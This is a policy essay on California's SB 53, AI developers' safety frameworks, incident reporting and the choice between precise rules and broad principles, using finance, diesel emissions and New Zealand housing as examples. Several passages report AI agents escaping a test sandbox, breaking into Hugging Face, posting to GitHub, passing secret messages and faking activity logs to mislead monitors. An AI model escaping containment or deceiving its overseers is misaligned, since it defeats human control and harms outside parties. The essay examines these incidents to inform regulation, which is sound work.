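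SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document, so it can apply to what a company says about its voluntary policy. Anthropic would probably not violate the law by breaking a promise in its RSP and admitting it, but it might if it claimed to have kept the promise. A company's statements about its voluntary policy are therefore worth collecting when checking compliance, because some may have legal consequences that the policy itself lacks.

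### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI also has two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its legal framework in California and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code, while its older Preparedness Framework remains voluntary.

| Clause | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To meet "baseline legal requirements" | To manage the most serious risks, including where the law asks for less |
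| Models | Those that meet the California or EU definition | Does not depend on a legal compute threshold |
| Risks | Cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control | Includes cybersecurity, but not loss of control, according to the Midas Project |
| Ratings | Three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control; none yet for manipulation | Levels that include "High" and "Critical" |
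| Safeguards | "Appropriate" ones, with no list for each tier | A "High" rating triggers safeguards, though OpenAI and its critics disagree about which |

A checker can judge how much the legal document binds OpenAI by asking, for each sentence, what the company would have to do to break it. OpenAI "may solicit" advice from outside experts, so it would still comply if it never asked anyone. It estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", so proving a breach would require showing that a missing tier was both appropriate and practicable.

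OpenAI's framework covers internal use more narrowly than SB 53 does. The law requires a company to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, "including" the risk that a model gets round human oversight. OpenAI's framework applies to internal models only "in some cases", and covers only the risk of getting round oversight, which the law gives as an example.

Some sentences in a framework describe past behaviour without promising to continue it. OpenAI writes that it "treated models as crossing a capability threshold" when it could not rule out that they had. That cautious policy would have settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, but the framework mentions it only as an example of what the company has done.

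The firmest promise in OpenAI's framework is that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and the framework sets no fixed test, so OpenAI would break this promise only if it released a model it had judged too dangerous. Outsiders can fully check whether OpenAI keeps its promise to publish material changes within 30 days, but the statute already requires that.

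This reading is limited because the EU's regulators receive a fuller framework than the public summary, and it may include the safeguards for each tier. Californians have only the document that OpenAI published.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its legal framework in May, then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the reports accompanying these models assigned a risk tier in any of the four categories. OpenAI instead assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework.

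OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices aligned with specific regulations.

The strength of the allegation varies by category. It is weak for harmful manipulation, because the framework has no tiers to assign in that category. For cyber offence, OpenAI can reasonably answer that it rated Astra "Critical", meaning that the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. That is close to the framework's description of Tier 3, so readers got the important information under a different label.

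Loss of control is harder to explain away. In its framework, OpenAI states without qualification that it currently estimates how severe and likely this risk is, and SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise its assessments and their results when it deploys a new frontier model. OpenAI seems to have broken that requirement if it assessed the risk but published no summary, or departed from its framework if it made no assessment.

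OpenAI still has some possible defences. The law lets a company put the information in a larger document, so OpenAI could point to similar tests elsewhere in its reports. Its Preparedness Framework has tracked AI self-improvement, which the newer framework treats as one source of loss of control. OpenAI could also argue that it was not yet practicable to apply tiers it calls largely "exploratory". But accepting that argument would leave the public with no assessment of a risk that OpenAI's models had just demonstrated by breaking out of a test.

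An earlier draft of the bill would have left much less room for dispute. Committee amendments described by the California State Assembly required developers to include capability thresholds in both their frameworks and their reports on each model, and to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold. The final text has no such explicit duty.

The Midas Project cannot take its interpretation to court, because only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty under the Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation had already argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provided no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

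### The Hugging Face break-in

The law faced its first big test as a source of information in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could hack inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with some of their usual safety filters switched off. The models were running as agents, able to carry out long tasks on their own. They escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for information that would help them do well on the evaluation. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own evaluation.

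No state law required OpenAI to report the hack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later said that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. This suggests that the threshold the hack failed to meet was about the seriousness of the incident, not the amount of compute used to train the models.

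SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-in caused none of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if several conditions hold at once.

| Condition | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | Agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs | Probably |
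| It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | The agents escaped the sandbox, and faked logs mislead whoever monitors them | Probably |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | The evaluation measured hacking, not deception | Probably |
| The manner demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents attacked a real company unprompted, but did limited damage | Doubtful |

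The last column is a judgement, and it differs from KQED's account on the third condition. The law excludes only tests designed to provoke deception against the developer, whereas KQED's account says it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena also think the break-in arguably falls outside this exclusion. They consider the fourth condition the hardest to satisfy, because almost any gain in capability raises the potential for catastrophe somewhat.

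When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's investigation revealed the faked logs in late August, after the state had announced its view. Arnold and Llerena identify the underlying mistake, which is that a company must establish complicated facts before it knows whether to report, although reports are meant to bring out such facts.

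Even a compulsory report would have revealed little. SB 53 requires the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The report would have stayed confidential, and the public would have learned of it only through anonymised annual statistics, which begin in 2027. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed far more, but also set the limits of the outside investigation. According to Mission Local, the investigators could examine only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

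The EU's rule did better. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act and note that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office, but they warn that future incidents may not qualify. California sued OpenAI in November (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026), but a lawsuit after a public scandal does not replace a rule that requires companies to report incidents.

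OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 in August. Constantin reports that it wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. The word "could" is an improvement because it removes the need to wait for injuries. Extending the law to unreleased models may matter less, because SB 53's reporting duty already applies to internal use. The main obstacle in July was the amount of harm the law required.

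OpenAI's definition also fits the Hugging Face case so closely that it would miss similar ones. The day before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, according to KQED, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub. That escape would count only if the post exposed somebody's confidential information. A model that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring but touched nobody else's systems would not count. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models that get round internal controls, but with better protections alone, the state would not know when those controls had failed.

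Arnold and Llerena propose basing reporting requirements on what the government needs to learn. Companies would report events that were unexpected, showed advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. An agency could adjust the list as it learned which events mattered. This stays much closer to the law's purpose, but it gives companies new terms to interpret, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting an event could claim to have expected it. The third trigger is the most useful against that excuse, because an escape from a sandbox is a security failure even if the company expected it.

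### The case for the design

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend laws like SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in bad rules for a technology policymakers do not understand, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies use their expertise to manage the risks now, while the state collects evidence for better rules later. Gallagher summarises a related argument by Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead.

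There was also a political reason. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, now believes it would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, and he may be right. But he told KQED that after the veto he worked with Newsom on a bill that was meaningful and "that he would sign".

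Some of the people behind *Trust but Verify* have since joined organisations with a stake in how the law is checked. Ball, who sat on its advisory group, has moved to OpenAI. One of the report's writers is now at Anthropic, and another is at the state office that receives the incident reports. The report still openly discusses the law's gaps, saying that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

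The second of those admissions is serious, because gathering evidence is the main justification for the design, and the law produced none in July. Verification is also weak. The report describes an approach in which public bodies can check what companies claim, but under SB 53 the Office of Emergency Services can only read what companies send, and has no power to inspect a developer or order an audit.

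The law has still been useful. The Midas Project could point to a missing assessment of loss of control only because OpenAI had to publish a framework that named the risk. Anthropic's legal document covers cyber offence and OpenAI's covers loss of control, dangers for which their voluntary documents had no formal threshold. SB 53 and the EU Code both name these dangers. But where SB 53 asked only for an "approach", OpenAI wrote "may" and "appropriate".

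Ball's point about the speed of change is a good reason to keep detailed test methods out of a statute. It is a much weaker reason to leave out a list of dangers, or a duty to state where each new model stands on each of them, because neither would become outdated quickly. It also doesn't show that the regulated company should write whatever the statute leaves out. Gallagher accepts that policymakers should not draft technical standards, but points out that in American accounting an independent expert board writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision.

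## When to write a precise rule and when a broad principle

A legislature, agency or expert board that writes a safety standard for AI companies has to decide how specific to make it. In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008), the legal scholar Julia Black shows the effects of that choice by writing one duty in three ways. The last column of the table is partly her analysis and partly inference.

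| Form | A broker's duty to its customers | How a firm might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-line rule | Execute every order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day | Combine small orders until they pass 10,000 |
| Detailed rule | Execute customers' orders within one business day, subject to definitions and a list of exceptions | Find a gap in the list |
| Principle | Pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly | Dispute what "fairly" means |

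The bright-line rule can also hurt the customers it is meant to protect, since some would get a better price if the broker spread their order over several days.

Black thinks precision brings certainty only up to a point, because every added condition creates new gaps and possible contradictions. In her view, a rule is certain when the firm, the regulator and any tribunal understand it in the same way. A rule that uses a word like "fairly" can therefore be quite certain in an industry where firms know what the regulator expects.

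A vague rule can also be unconstitutional. Ford (2010), in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, notes that Montana once required drivers only to drive at a "reasonable and prudent" speed. The state's supreme court held that the rule was too vague to satisfy due process, and Montana repealed it in 1999. An American drafter who attaches penalties to a word like "safe" should expect a similar challenge.

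### Principles on paper and in practice

Black distinguishes four forms of principles-based regulation, according to whether the principles appear in the rulebook, in the regulator's conduct, or in both.

| Form | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Principles in the rulebook, whatever officials do with them | American accounting standards at the time of Enron, whose relevant provisions were almost identical to Britain's but worked differently in practice |
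| Substantive | A regulator that works by purpose and outcome, whatever is in the rulebook | British Columbia's securities commission, which changed its supervision although its new statute never came into force |
| Full | Both of these | The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator |
| Polycentric | Full, with outsiders helping to work out what the principles mean | London's junior stock market, AIM, where every company must keep an adviser who guides it on the rules |

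A regulator that takes a substantive approach discusses a rule's purpose with firms, judges results and inspects firms' internal controls. It raises penalties gradually when a firm will not change.

By this classification, parts of California's SB 53 are principles-based only in form. The open-ended duty to describe an "approach" gives the company the freedom of a principle, but it comes without any power to inspect, and so without the supervision that is supposed to accompany that freedom.

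### How principles turn back into rules

Black also describes seven paradoxes of this kind of regulation, several of which explain how literal compliance returns. AIM's rules did not specify how many shares a new company had to offer the public, but the London Stock Exchange's rule of thumb was at least 10%. Officials like such figures because they save time and make decisions consistent. But once companies know the figure, they can aim for it as they would for a written limit. Other companies may break the unwritten rule without knowing it exists.

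Guidance can have the same effect. The FSA explained what it meant by fair treatment in so many speeches and papers that compliance staff and lawyers searched each new one for hints. Consultants sold broadly similar systems to many firms, and Black reports anecdotal evidence of an "arms race" to buy the latest and most expensive. A firm could show the regulator its system instead of how its customers had fared.

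Enforcement affects whether firms become too cautious or too careless. If a regulator punishes every mistake, firms demand detailed rules to protect themselves. If it never punishes anyone, they have little reason to take the principle seriously. In the earlier example, real compliance became cheaper than restructuring once the chance of a successful challenge passed 35%. Under a principle, a firm has to guess that chance. A nervous board that guesses 50% will comply, perhaps excessively, while one that has watched the regulator back down may guess 5% and restructure.

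Black worries about firms guessing what a principle requires. If a firm treats a wrong interpretation as one more risk to manage, non-compliance becomes an option it can choose when it is willing to accept the consequences. Consultants were already advising banks to decide how much of that risk they would accept.

### Britain's experience before the crisis

In April 2007 the FSA published its plan for "more principles-based" regulation. The FSA argued that detailed rules had failed to prevent the mis-selling of financial products and led firms to focus on the letter of the rules. It already had eleven Principles for Business, which were short general duties such as treating customers fairly, but the rest of its handbook was still several thousand pages long.

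The FSA had already used the Principles in 2005 to punish trades that broke no specific rule. Traders at Citigroup had built a program that sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets for days. Nobody had imagined them, so a rulebook of specific prohibitions would have given the FSA no grounds to act. Relying only on the duties to act with care and to control risk, it fined Citigroup £4 million and took the firm's £9.96 million profit.

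The FSA at first assured firms that it would not punish them for breaking a Principle alone. But cases based only on Principles rose from 30% of its enforcement actions in 2006/07 to 44% a year later, according to *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010).

Its largest programme, Treating Customers Fairly, built a system of supervision on one Principle. The FSA set six outcomes, including that advice should suit the customer and that products should perform as firms had led people to expect. Firms had to produce evidence of fair treatment at every stage, from product design to complaint handling, and test their own sales staff with "mystery shoppers".

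Firms still looked for something easier to measure. Some offered customer satisfaction surveys as evidence that they had sold suitable products. The FSA objected that customers often cannot judge a complicated product and may be happy with an unsuitable one. If a precise rule had required only 90% satisfaction, firms could have complied with it while selling unsuitable products.

### The crisis of 2008

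The failure of the bank Northern Rock and the wider financial crisis that followed ruined the reputation of principles-based regulation. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles", and the FSA began to call itself "outcomes-focused" instead.

The Principles stayed in force, but the FSA changed how it supervised firms. It increased its supervisory staff by 30%. Between October 2008 and January 2010, it interviewed 332 candidates for influential posts at financial firms and rejected 25. It also raised its fines and began to pursue senior individuals as well as firms.

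Black concludes that the FSA arguably erred by not being principles-based enough. It never supervised the soundness of large banks as closely as it supervised Treating Customers Fairly. Northern Rock was supposed to receive "close and continuous" monitoring, but the contact was remote and occasional. Supervisors checked whether banks had risk procedures and left business decisions to management. Lord Turner, who became the FSA's chairman during the crisis, recalled political pressure to make regulation even lighter.

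Ford also notes that American securities regulation, which relied more on rules, did no better in the crisis. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had seven people overseeing five major investment firms under a programme that let the firms calculate capital needs with their own risk models. The team completed no inspections of those firms in the 18 months before Bear Stearns collapsed. Much of the dangerous trading also took place in markets that neither kind of regulation covered.

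The comparison makes it hard to blame the crisis on principles-based drafting. It is evidence against letting firms design their own controls without checking those controls, which is close to what the AI framework laws do. But if we blame every failure of principles on supervision, no evidence could ever count against principles. Principles need regulators who will make contested judgements about powerful firms, and in Britain political pressure discouraged regulators from making them. Drafters should treat this as a predictable drawback of principles, even if better supervision could in theory avoid it.

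Ford accepts that some matters may need bright lines, such as how much capital a bank must hold. A fixed minimum is crude, but it takes fewer staff to check and leaves less room for a bank's own models.

### Payment protection insurance and the Consumer Duty

Payment protection insurance soon tested the Principles on a much larger scale. It covers loan repayments if the borrower falls ill or loses their job. Banks sold millions of policies, many to people who could never have claimed. Early penalties were small. In 2008 the FSA fined the furniture chain Land of Leather £210,000, and its chief executive £14,000, for letting untrained staff sell the insurance.

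In 2010 the FSA told firms to judge complaints about past sales against the Principles as well as the detailed selling rules. The British Bankers' Association went to court, arguing that a Principle could not make a firm liable for compensation where specific rules covered the same conduct. The argument had some basis, since customers cannot sue a firm directly for breaking a Principle. The High Court rejected it in April 2011, and firms eventually paid more than £38 billion in redress.

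The defence of literal compliance therefore failed under the Principles, at enormous cost to the banks. But this came years after the sales, and the banks complained that the regulator was changing the rules retrospectively. Money can largely repair the harm from a bad insurance policy, but a principle that works only after the harm is done is much less useful against the catastrophes that AI laws are meant to prevent.

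Britain then tried to act earlier. In July 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority, which had replaced the FSA as regulator of firms' conduct, introduced the Consumer Duty. Its central principle is that a firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Three general rules come under it (act in good faith, avoid foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives), along with more detailed requirements on products, price, understanding and support.

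An early result concerned guaranteed asset protection insurance, which covers the difference between what a driver paid or owes for a car and what an ordinary insurer pays if it is written off. The regulator found that only 6% of premiums went to customers in claims, while some firms paid up to 70% in commission to sellers. Although no rule had capped the commission, insurers with about 80% of the market agreed in February 2024 to suspend sales. The regulator later let firms resume once they had improved the product's value. It could act quickly partly because it had claims data that made the poor value obvious. Comparable data on AI safeguards barely exist, and one insurance product is weak evidence of how the Duty has worked across the industry.

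### Studies that compare the two forms

Accounting provides a more direct test, because one set of standards has used a precise rule and another a broad principle for the same transaction. A company that leases an aircraft for most of its working life has, in effect, bought it with borrowed money. American standards used to require the company to show the debt if the lease met any of several criteria, such as covering at least 75% of the asset's life or having payments worth at least 90% of its value. An 18-year lease on an aircraft with a 25-year life covers 72%, so the debt could stay off the balance sheet if the lease met none of the other criteria. International standards instead required the company to show the debt if the lease transferred substantially all the risks and rewards of ownership.

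Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, asked experienced financial executives to classify a lease under a more precise or a less precise standard. Executives given the less precise standard were less likely to choose the aggressive treatment, which kept the debt out of the accounts. Because this was an experiment, the wording of the standard is a credible cause of the difference, but the executives had no real bonus or share price at stake.

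*Evidence from Auditors about Managers' and Auditors' Earnings Management Decisions* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2002) draws on 515 examples of clients trying to manipulate reported earnings, described by 253 auditors at one large firm. Where standards were precise, managers tended to structure transactions around them. Where standards were imprecise, managers tended to bend their judgements instead, for example by changing an estimate. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction in either of these situations. The study covers only attempts that auditors noticed and remembered, but it suggests that replacing a rule with a principle changes the method of manipulation and may not stop it.

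Precise rules also make it easier for auditors and compliance officers to say no, as Black notes, citing other work by Nelson. Similarly, an engineer who wants to delay a model's release is in a stronger position with a failed test than with a feeling that the model is not "safe".

Research on nursing homes suggests that precise rules may not make inspections more consistent. John and Valerie Braithwaite compared Australia, which judged homes against 31 broad standards, with the United States, which had more than 500 federal standards. In Australia, the overall ratings of official inspectors and independent raters correlated at 0.93 or higher. American inspectors could not check hundreds of items properly on one visit, so different inspectors concentrated on different ones. The countries also differed in many other ways, and inspectors can agree about a home without improving its care. But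 the result fits Black's argument that certainty depends on shared understanding.

The British Columbia securities commission studied four brokerage firms whose industry body required them to review transactions daily and monthly. Ford reports that the firms thought these reviews missed the worst abuses, which appear only as patterns over time, and that each had built a second system to find them. The firms had an interest in lighter rules, but their complaint is more believable because they were voluntarily paying for the second system.

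In He's simulation, more firms clustered near a clear limit than near a vague one, which agrees with the lease experiment. The evidence that precise rules encourage creative compliance is fairly good. The evidence that principles produce better results is weaker and comes mostly from places with active inspectors.

### Starting with principles for AI

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments first require frontier AI developers to follow high-level principles, with precise rules for a few matters. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee how developers applied the principles, while governments urgently built up their own expertise. As safety practices matured, more of the requirements would become rules.

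A statute might begin with the principle that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure. A regulator could later require developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, and a standards body could specify the test. Officials and experts could then change the details more easily than if they were written into the statute.

The proposal rests on seven assumptions and acknowledges that more rules might be better if those assumptions are wrong. The right-hand column shows how well each assumption fits the cases in earlier sections.

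| Assumption | How well it holds |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and changing quickly | Well: OpenAI's own test led to the Hugging Face break-in |
| Many safety practices are new | Well: OpenAI had no robust test for long-term autonomy |
| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Plausibly, though outside evaluators also contribute |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Well: Karnofsky described pressure to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities |
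| Regulators have little expertise or information | Well in California, where officials depend on what companies send |
| Regulators can judge company practices better than they can write detailed rules | Doubtful where they cannot inspect |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Probably, for the few large companies at the frontier |

The assumptions about incentives and expertise support different approaches. Not knowing the best safeguards is a reason to avoid detailed rules, but a company with the wrong incentives will interpret a principle in its own favour. Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend specific rules or considerable oversight where incentives diverge. Principles need that oversight from the first day. A government that passes them now and plans to hire the experts later has adopted the riskiest part of the proposal without the oversight it depends on.

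Regulation sometimes moves from specific rules to broad principles. American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements, then moved towards principles from the 1990s, after accidents such as Three Mile Island had shown that the requirements could not prevent disasters. But they started with more expertise than the industry because the military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators start with less expertise than the AI industry.

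### What a regulator would need

Ford's lessons from the financial crisis define "expertise" more exactly. A regulator needs enough staff, reliable information from inside firms, people who can test the firms' models independently, and enough scepticism to disagree. Outside evaluators such as METR could supply some of the technical skill, but a public body must still be able to act on their findings. The evaluators also need access that the company cannot withdraw when the results are awkward.

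Shared understanding is also missing, as the dispute over OpenAI's misalignment safeguards showed. This should be easier to fix than in finance because there are few frontier developers. A regulator could rule on each disputed term and publish the ruling for the other developers. Over time the rulings would become fixed rules, as Black predicts, but the regulator would write them instead of the company.

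Trust is the most awkward condition because principles can help to build it but cannot work well unless some already exists. Black calls this the ultimate paradox. After the financial crisis, she thought the loss of trust might be fatal to principles-based supervision in Britain. The payment protection case and the Consumer Duty both came after that loss, which suggests she was too pessimistic. Inspection and data seem able to replace at least some of the trust. That matters for AI because companies have given outsiders several reasons to doubt how they interpret their own promises.

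Enforcement also has to be credible. Escalating it gradually works for small, repeated breaches, such as a broker's unsuitable sales. It works much less well for the release of a dangerous model, because the first serious breach could be catastrophic. Regulators would therefore need to challenge a doubtful interpretation of an obligation while the model was still in testing.

### Dividing the work between rules and principles

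Ford suggests using a precise rule when the requirement is easy to describe, easy to verify, fairly stable and a good stand-in for the real goal. A deadline for reporting a serious incident meets these conditions, as does a duty to state where each new model stands on each named danger. A compute threshold is easy to describe and verify, but its link to capability has not been stable. "Adequate safeguards" cannot yet be turned into a single precise rule, since nobody knows which safeguards will be adequate for next year's models.

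Black recommends using both forms, with principles to cover the gaps that firms find in detailed rules. Suppose that after the Hugging Face break-in, a regulator banned companies from testing a model's hacking ability on any computer connected to the internet. The rule would prohibit some harmless tests, but an inspector could check compliance in an afternoon. A company might then try to avoid the rule by describing its hacking test as a test of general programming. A principle that developers must contain any model capable of attacking outside systems would apply whatever the company called the test.

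## How to write an obligation on outcomes

A principle that developers must contain dangerous models leaves someone to decide what containment requires. An outcome obligation avoids that question by naming a result, such as "No model under test may enter an outside computer without its owner's permission." Regulators usually call such duties performance standards, and call rules that prescribe the method design standards. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, argues that well-crafted performance standards are often more effective and efficient because firms can choose how to meet them.

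The drafter has four choices to make:

1. Choose the result. It should come from the sentence that describes the danger, and outsiders should be able to tell whether it has happened.
2. Choose the measure. For an escaped model, this might be the company's network logs.
3. Choose when to judge the result, such as after every test, once a year or only after someone suffers damage.
4. Decide who pays if the result is bad, and check that they will have the money.

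An obligation on outcomes can still lead to literal compliance, because an inspector sees only a measurement of the result, and a firm can satisfy the measurement without achieving the result. In July, OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs. Under a rule that relied on those logs, a failure could have looked like a success.

### Diesel engines in the laboratory

American law limits diesel engines' emissions of nitrogen oxide, a cause of smog. In the 1990s, regulators tested truck engines in a laboratory at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, then averaged the readings. According to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, manufacturers built engines that passed, but after some time on the road the engines' computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix to improve responsiveness, increasing emissions.

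Suppose the limit is 4 grams per unit of work. A truck engine emits 4 grams under test conditions, so it passes every test. But it emits 10 grams when cruising on a motorway, where the truck does 70% of its work. Its real average is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10, or 8.2 grams, which is more than twice the limit.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued the leading engine manufacturers in 1998. They agreed to pay $83 million, the largest settlement the agency had collected in an enforcement action until then, according to Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. The manufacturers had a real argument because, as the Independent Institute points out, the engines met the EPA's standard on the EPA's own test, using electronic controls the agency had approved. The Institute regards the suit as regulation by litigation, but *Taking Enforcement on its Own Terms* argues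 that it was an ordinary enforcement action. The dispute was about whether passing the test was all the law required. A drafter can settle that in advance by writing that the limit applies on the road and that the test is only one way of checking it.

Volkswagen's conduct was much worse. Some of its diesel engines could not meet the American limits without losing performance, so the company installed a device to get round the laboratory tests, as Resources' *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions* explains. Software recognised the test and turned the emission controls fully on. The EPA said in 2015 that on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. The evasion lasted seven years, according to The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, and the judgment against the company was $14.7 billion, according to Coglianese and Nash. The law explicitly banned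 such devices, but it took researchers measuring emissions on the road to expose this one.

For AI, the equivalent of a laboratory test is the evaluation a company runs before release, and the equivalent of a road test is a check on the finished product, with its tools and filters, as customers use it. To check whether the filters work, an inspector could open ordinary customer accounts on dates the company can't predict and try to get help making a virus. The company would then have to make the filters work for every customer, not just for an examiner. This fits He's simulation, in which a check on actual harm helped much more than unpredictable audits alone. Such inspections would not help with dangers that arise before release, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

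### New Zealand's leaking houses

New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 led to a national code that described how buildings should perform and let builders choose the materials and methods. External walls had to keep out water that could damage the building. Cladding generally had to last at least 15 years, and the structural frame at least 50.

That is what a buyer wants from a house. But many builders fixed cladding directly to the frame, with no gap for water to drain away, and from the late 1990s they often used untreated timber, which rots quickly when wet. At inspection, a wall that will rot in eight years looks much like a sound one. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion, or roughly NZ$270,000 per home. The Regulatory Review says the performance-based approach contributed to the failure.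 Poor workmanship and weak inspection also contributed.

Owners generally had only ten years from the building work to sue. If the cladding failed in year 12, it had broken the 15-year requirement, but the owner could no longer recover anything. Even owners who sued in time often found that the developer had set up a company for one project and then wound it up. Local councils, which had approved the work, paid much of the compensation.

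So a drafter should make liability last at least as long as the promised result, and ensure that someone solvent remains liable throughout. Checking for early signs of failure, such as damp inside a wall in its second year, also helps. Harm from AI can be delayed too. If a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and somebody may find a dangerous use for them years later, when the company has moved on to other work or closed.

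### When the harm is bigger than the firm

A large housing developer can afford to fix a leaking house, but an AI catastrophe might cost more than any company owns. That possibility weakens even a perfectly enforced duty to pay for the damage.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and a safeguard that costs $1 billion a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would reduce expected annual damage by 0.5% of $1 trillion, or $5 billion. The public would want the company to buy it, but the company cannot lose more than it has.

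| Most the company can pay | Expected saving from the safeguard | Worth $1 billion to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0.1 billion | No |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| $200 billion | $1 billion | Breaks even |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | Yes |

In general, liability persuades a firm to buy a safeguard only if

**cost < fall in probability × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets**

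If victims also have only a 50% chance of proving that the model caused the damage, the break-even point doubles to $400 billion. Raising the penalty doesn't further deter a company that would already lose everything. A company's stock market value can overstate what it could pay, because it reflects the profits that investors expect, and many of those would vanish after a catastrophe.

### Compulsory insurance

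Governments could make companies insure a model before running it. For $200 billion of cover, a premium equal to the expected payout would be $2 billion a year, or 1% of the cover. The safeguard would halve the premium, and the $1 billion saving would pay for the safeguard. The company would pay for the risk before anything went wrong, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect because its own money would be at stake.

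Finding an insurer is difficult because nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and a single disaster could produce claims on many policies at once. The insurer might then also be unable to pay for all the harm. If no one offers the cover, compulsory insurance acts as a ban. A legislature that does not want a ban will be tempted to reduce the requirement until it covers only ordinary accidents.

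The American nuclear industry pools liability under the Price–Anderson Act. Each operator buys private insurance, and after a serious accident at any plant, all operators must contribute up to a cap. A similar pool of frontier AI developers would be small, but each member would have a financial reason to worry about the most careless one. If contributions were capped, the public would still bear any losses above the cap.

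### Limits on probability

Another approach is to limit the risk itself, such as by requiring that a model's chance of causing a catastrophe stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. The size of the company's assets then matters less, because the company can break the rule before anyone is harmed. But nobody can observe that probability. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000, a regulator would have to observe about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe.

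The company therefore has to calculate it. Suppose it estimates a 1 in 10 chance that a capable attacker seeks the model's help in a given year, a 1 in 100 chance that the filters then fail, and a 1 in 100 chance that the attack succeeds. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100,000, well below the limit. If each estimate is too low by a factor of three, the real risk is 27 times higher, or about 1 in 3,700, which exceeds the limit. These estimates would be far easier to manipulate than the accounting estimates that managers adjusted under imprecise standards.

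A probability limit is still useful if someone other than the developer makes the estimate, or if the developer must publish each step of the calculation. Critics can argue with "1 in 100" in a way they cannot argue with "acceptable". But in practice the limit only obliges the developer to produce a convincing calculation, and does not guarantee the result.

### Charging for near misses

A third approach attaches liability to smaller, more frequent events that may lead to a catastrophe. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI recently admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If one such event in 10,000 led to $1 trillion in damage (a figure chosen only for illustration), the expected damage from each event would be $100 million. Charging that amount each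 time would total $8 billion for 80 events. A large developer could pay that and would have a strong reason to prevent further events.

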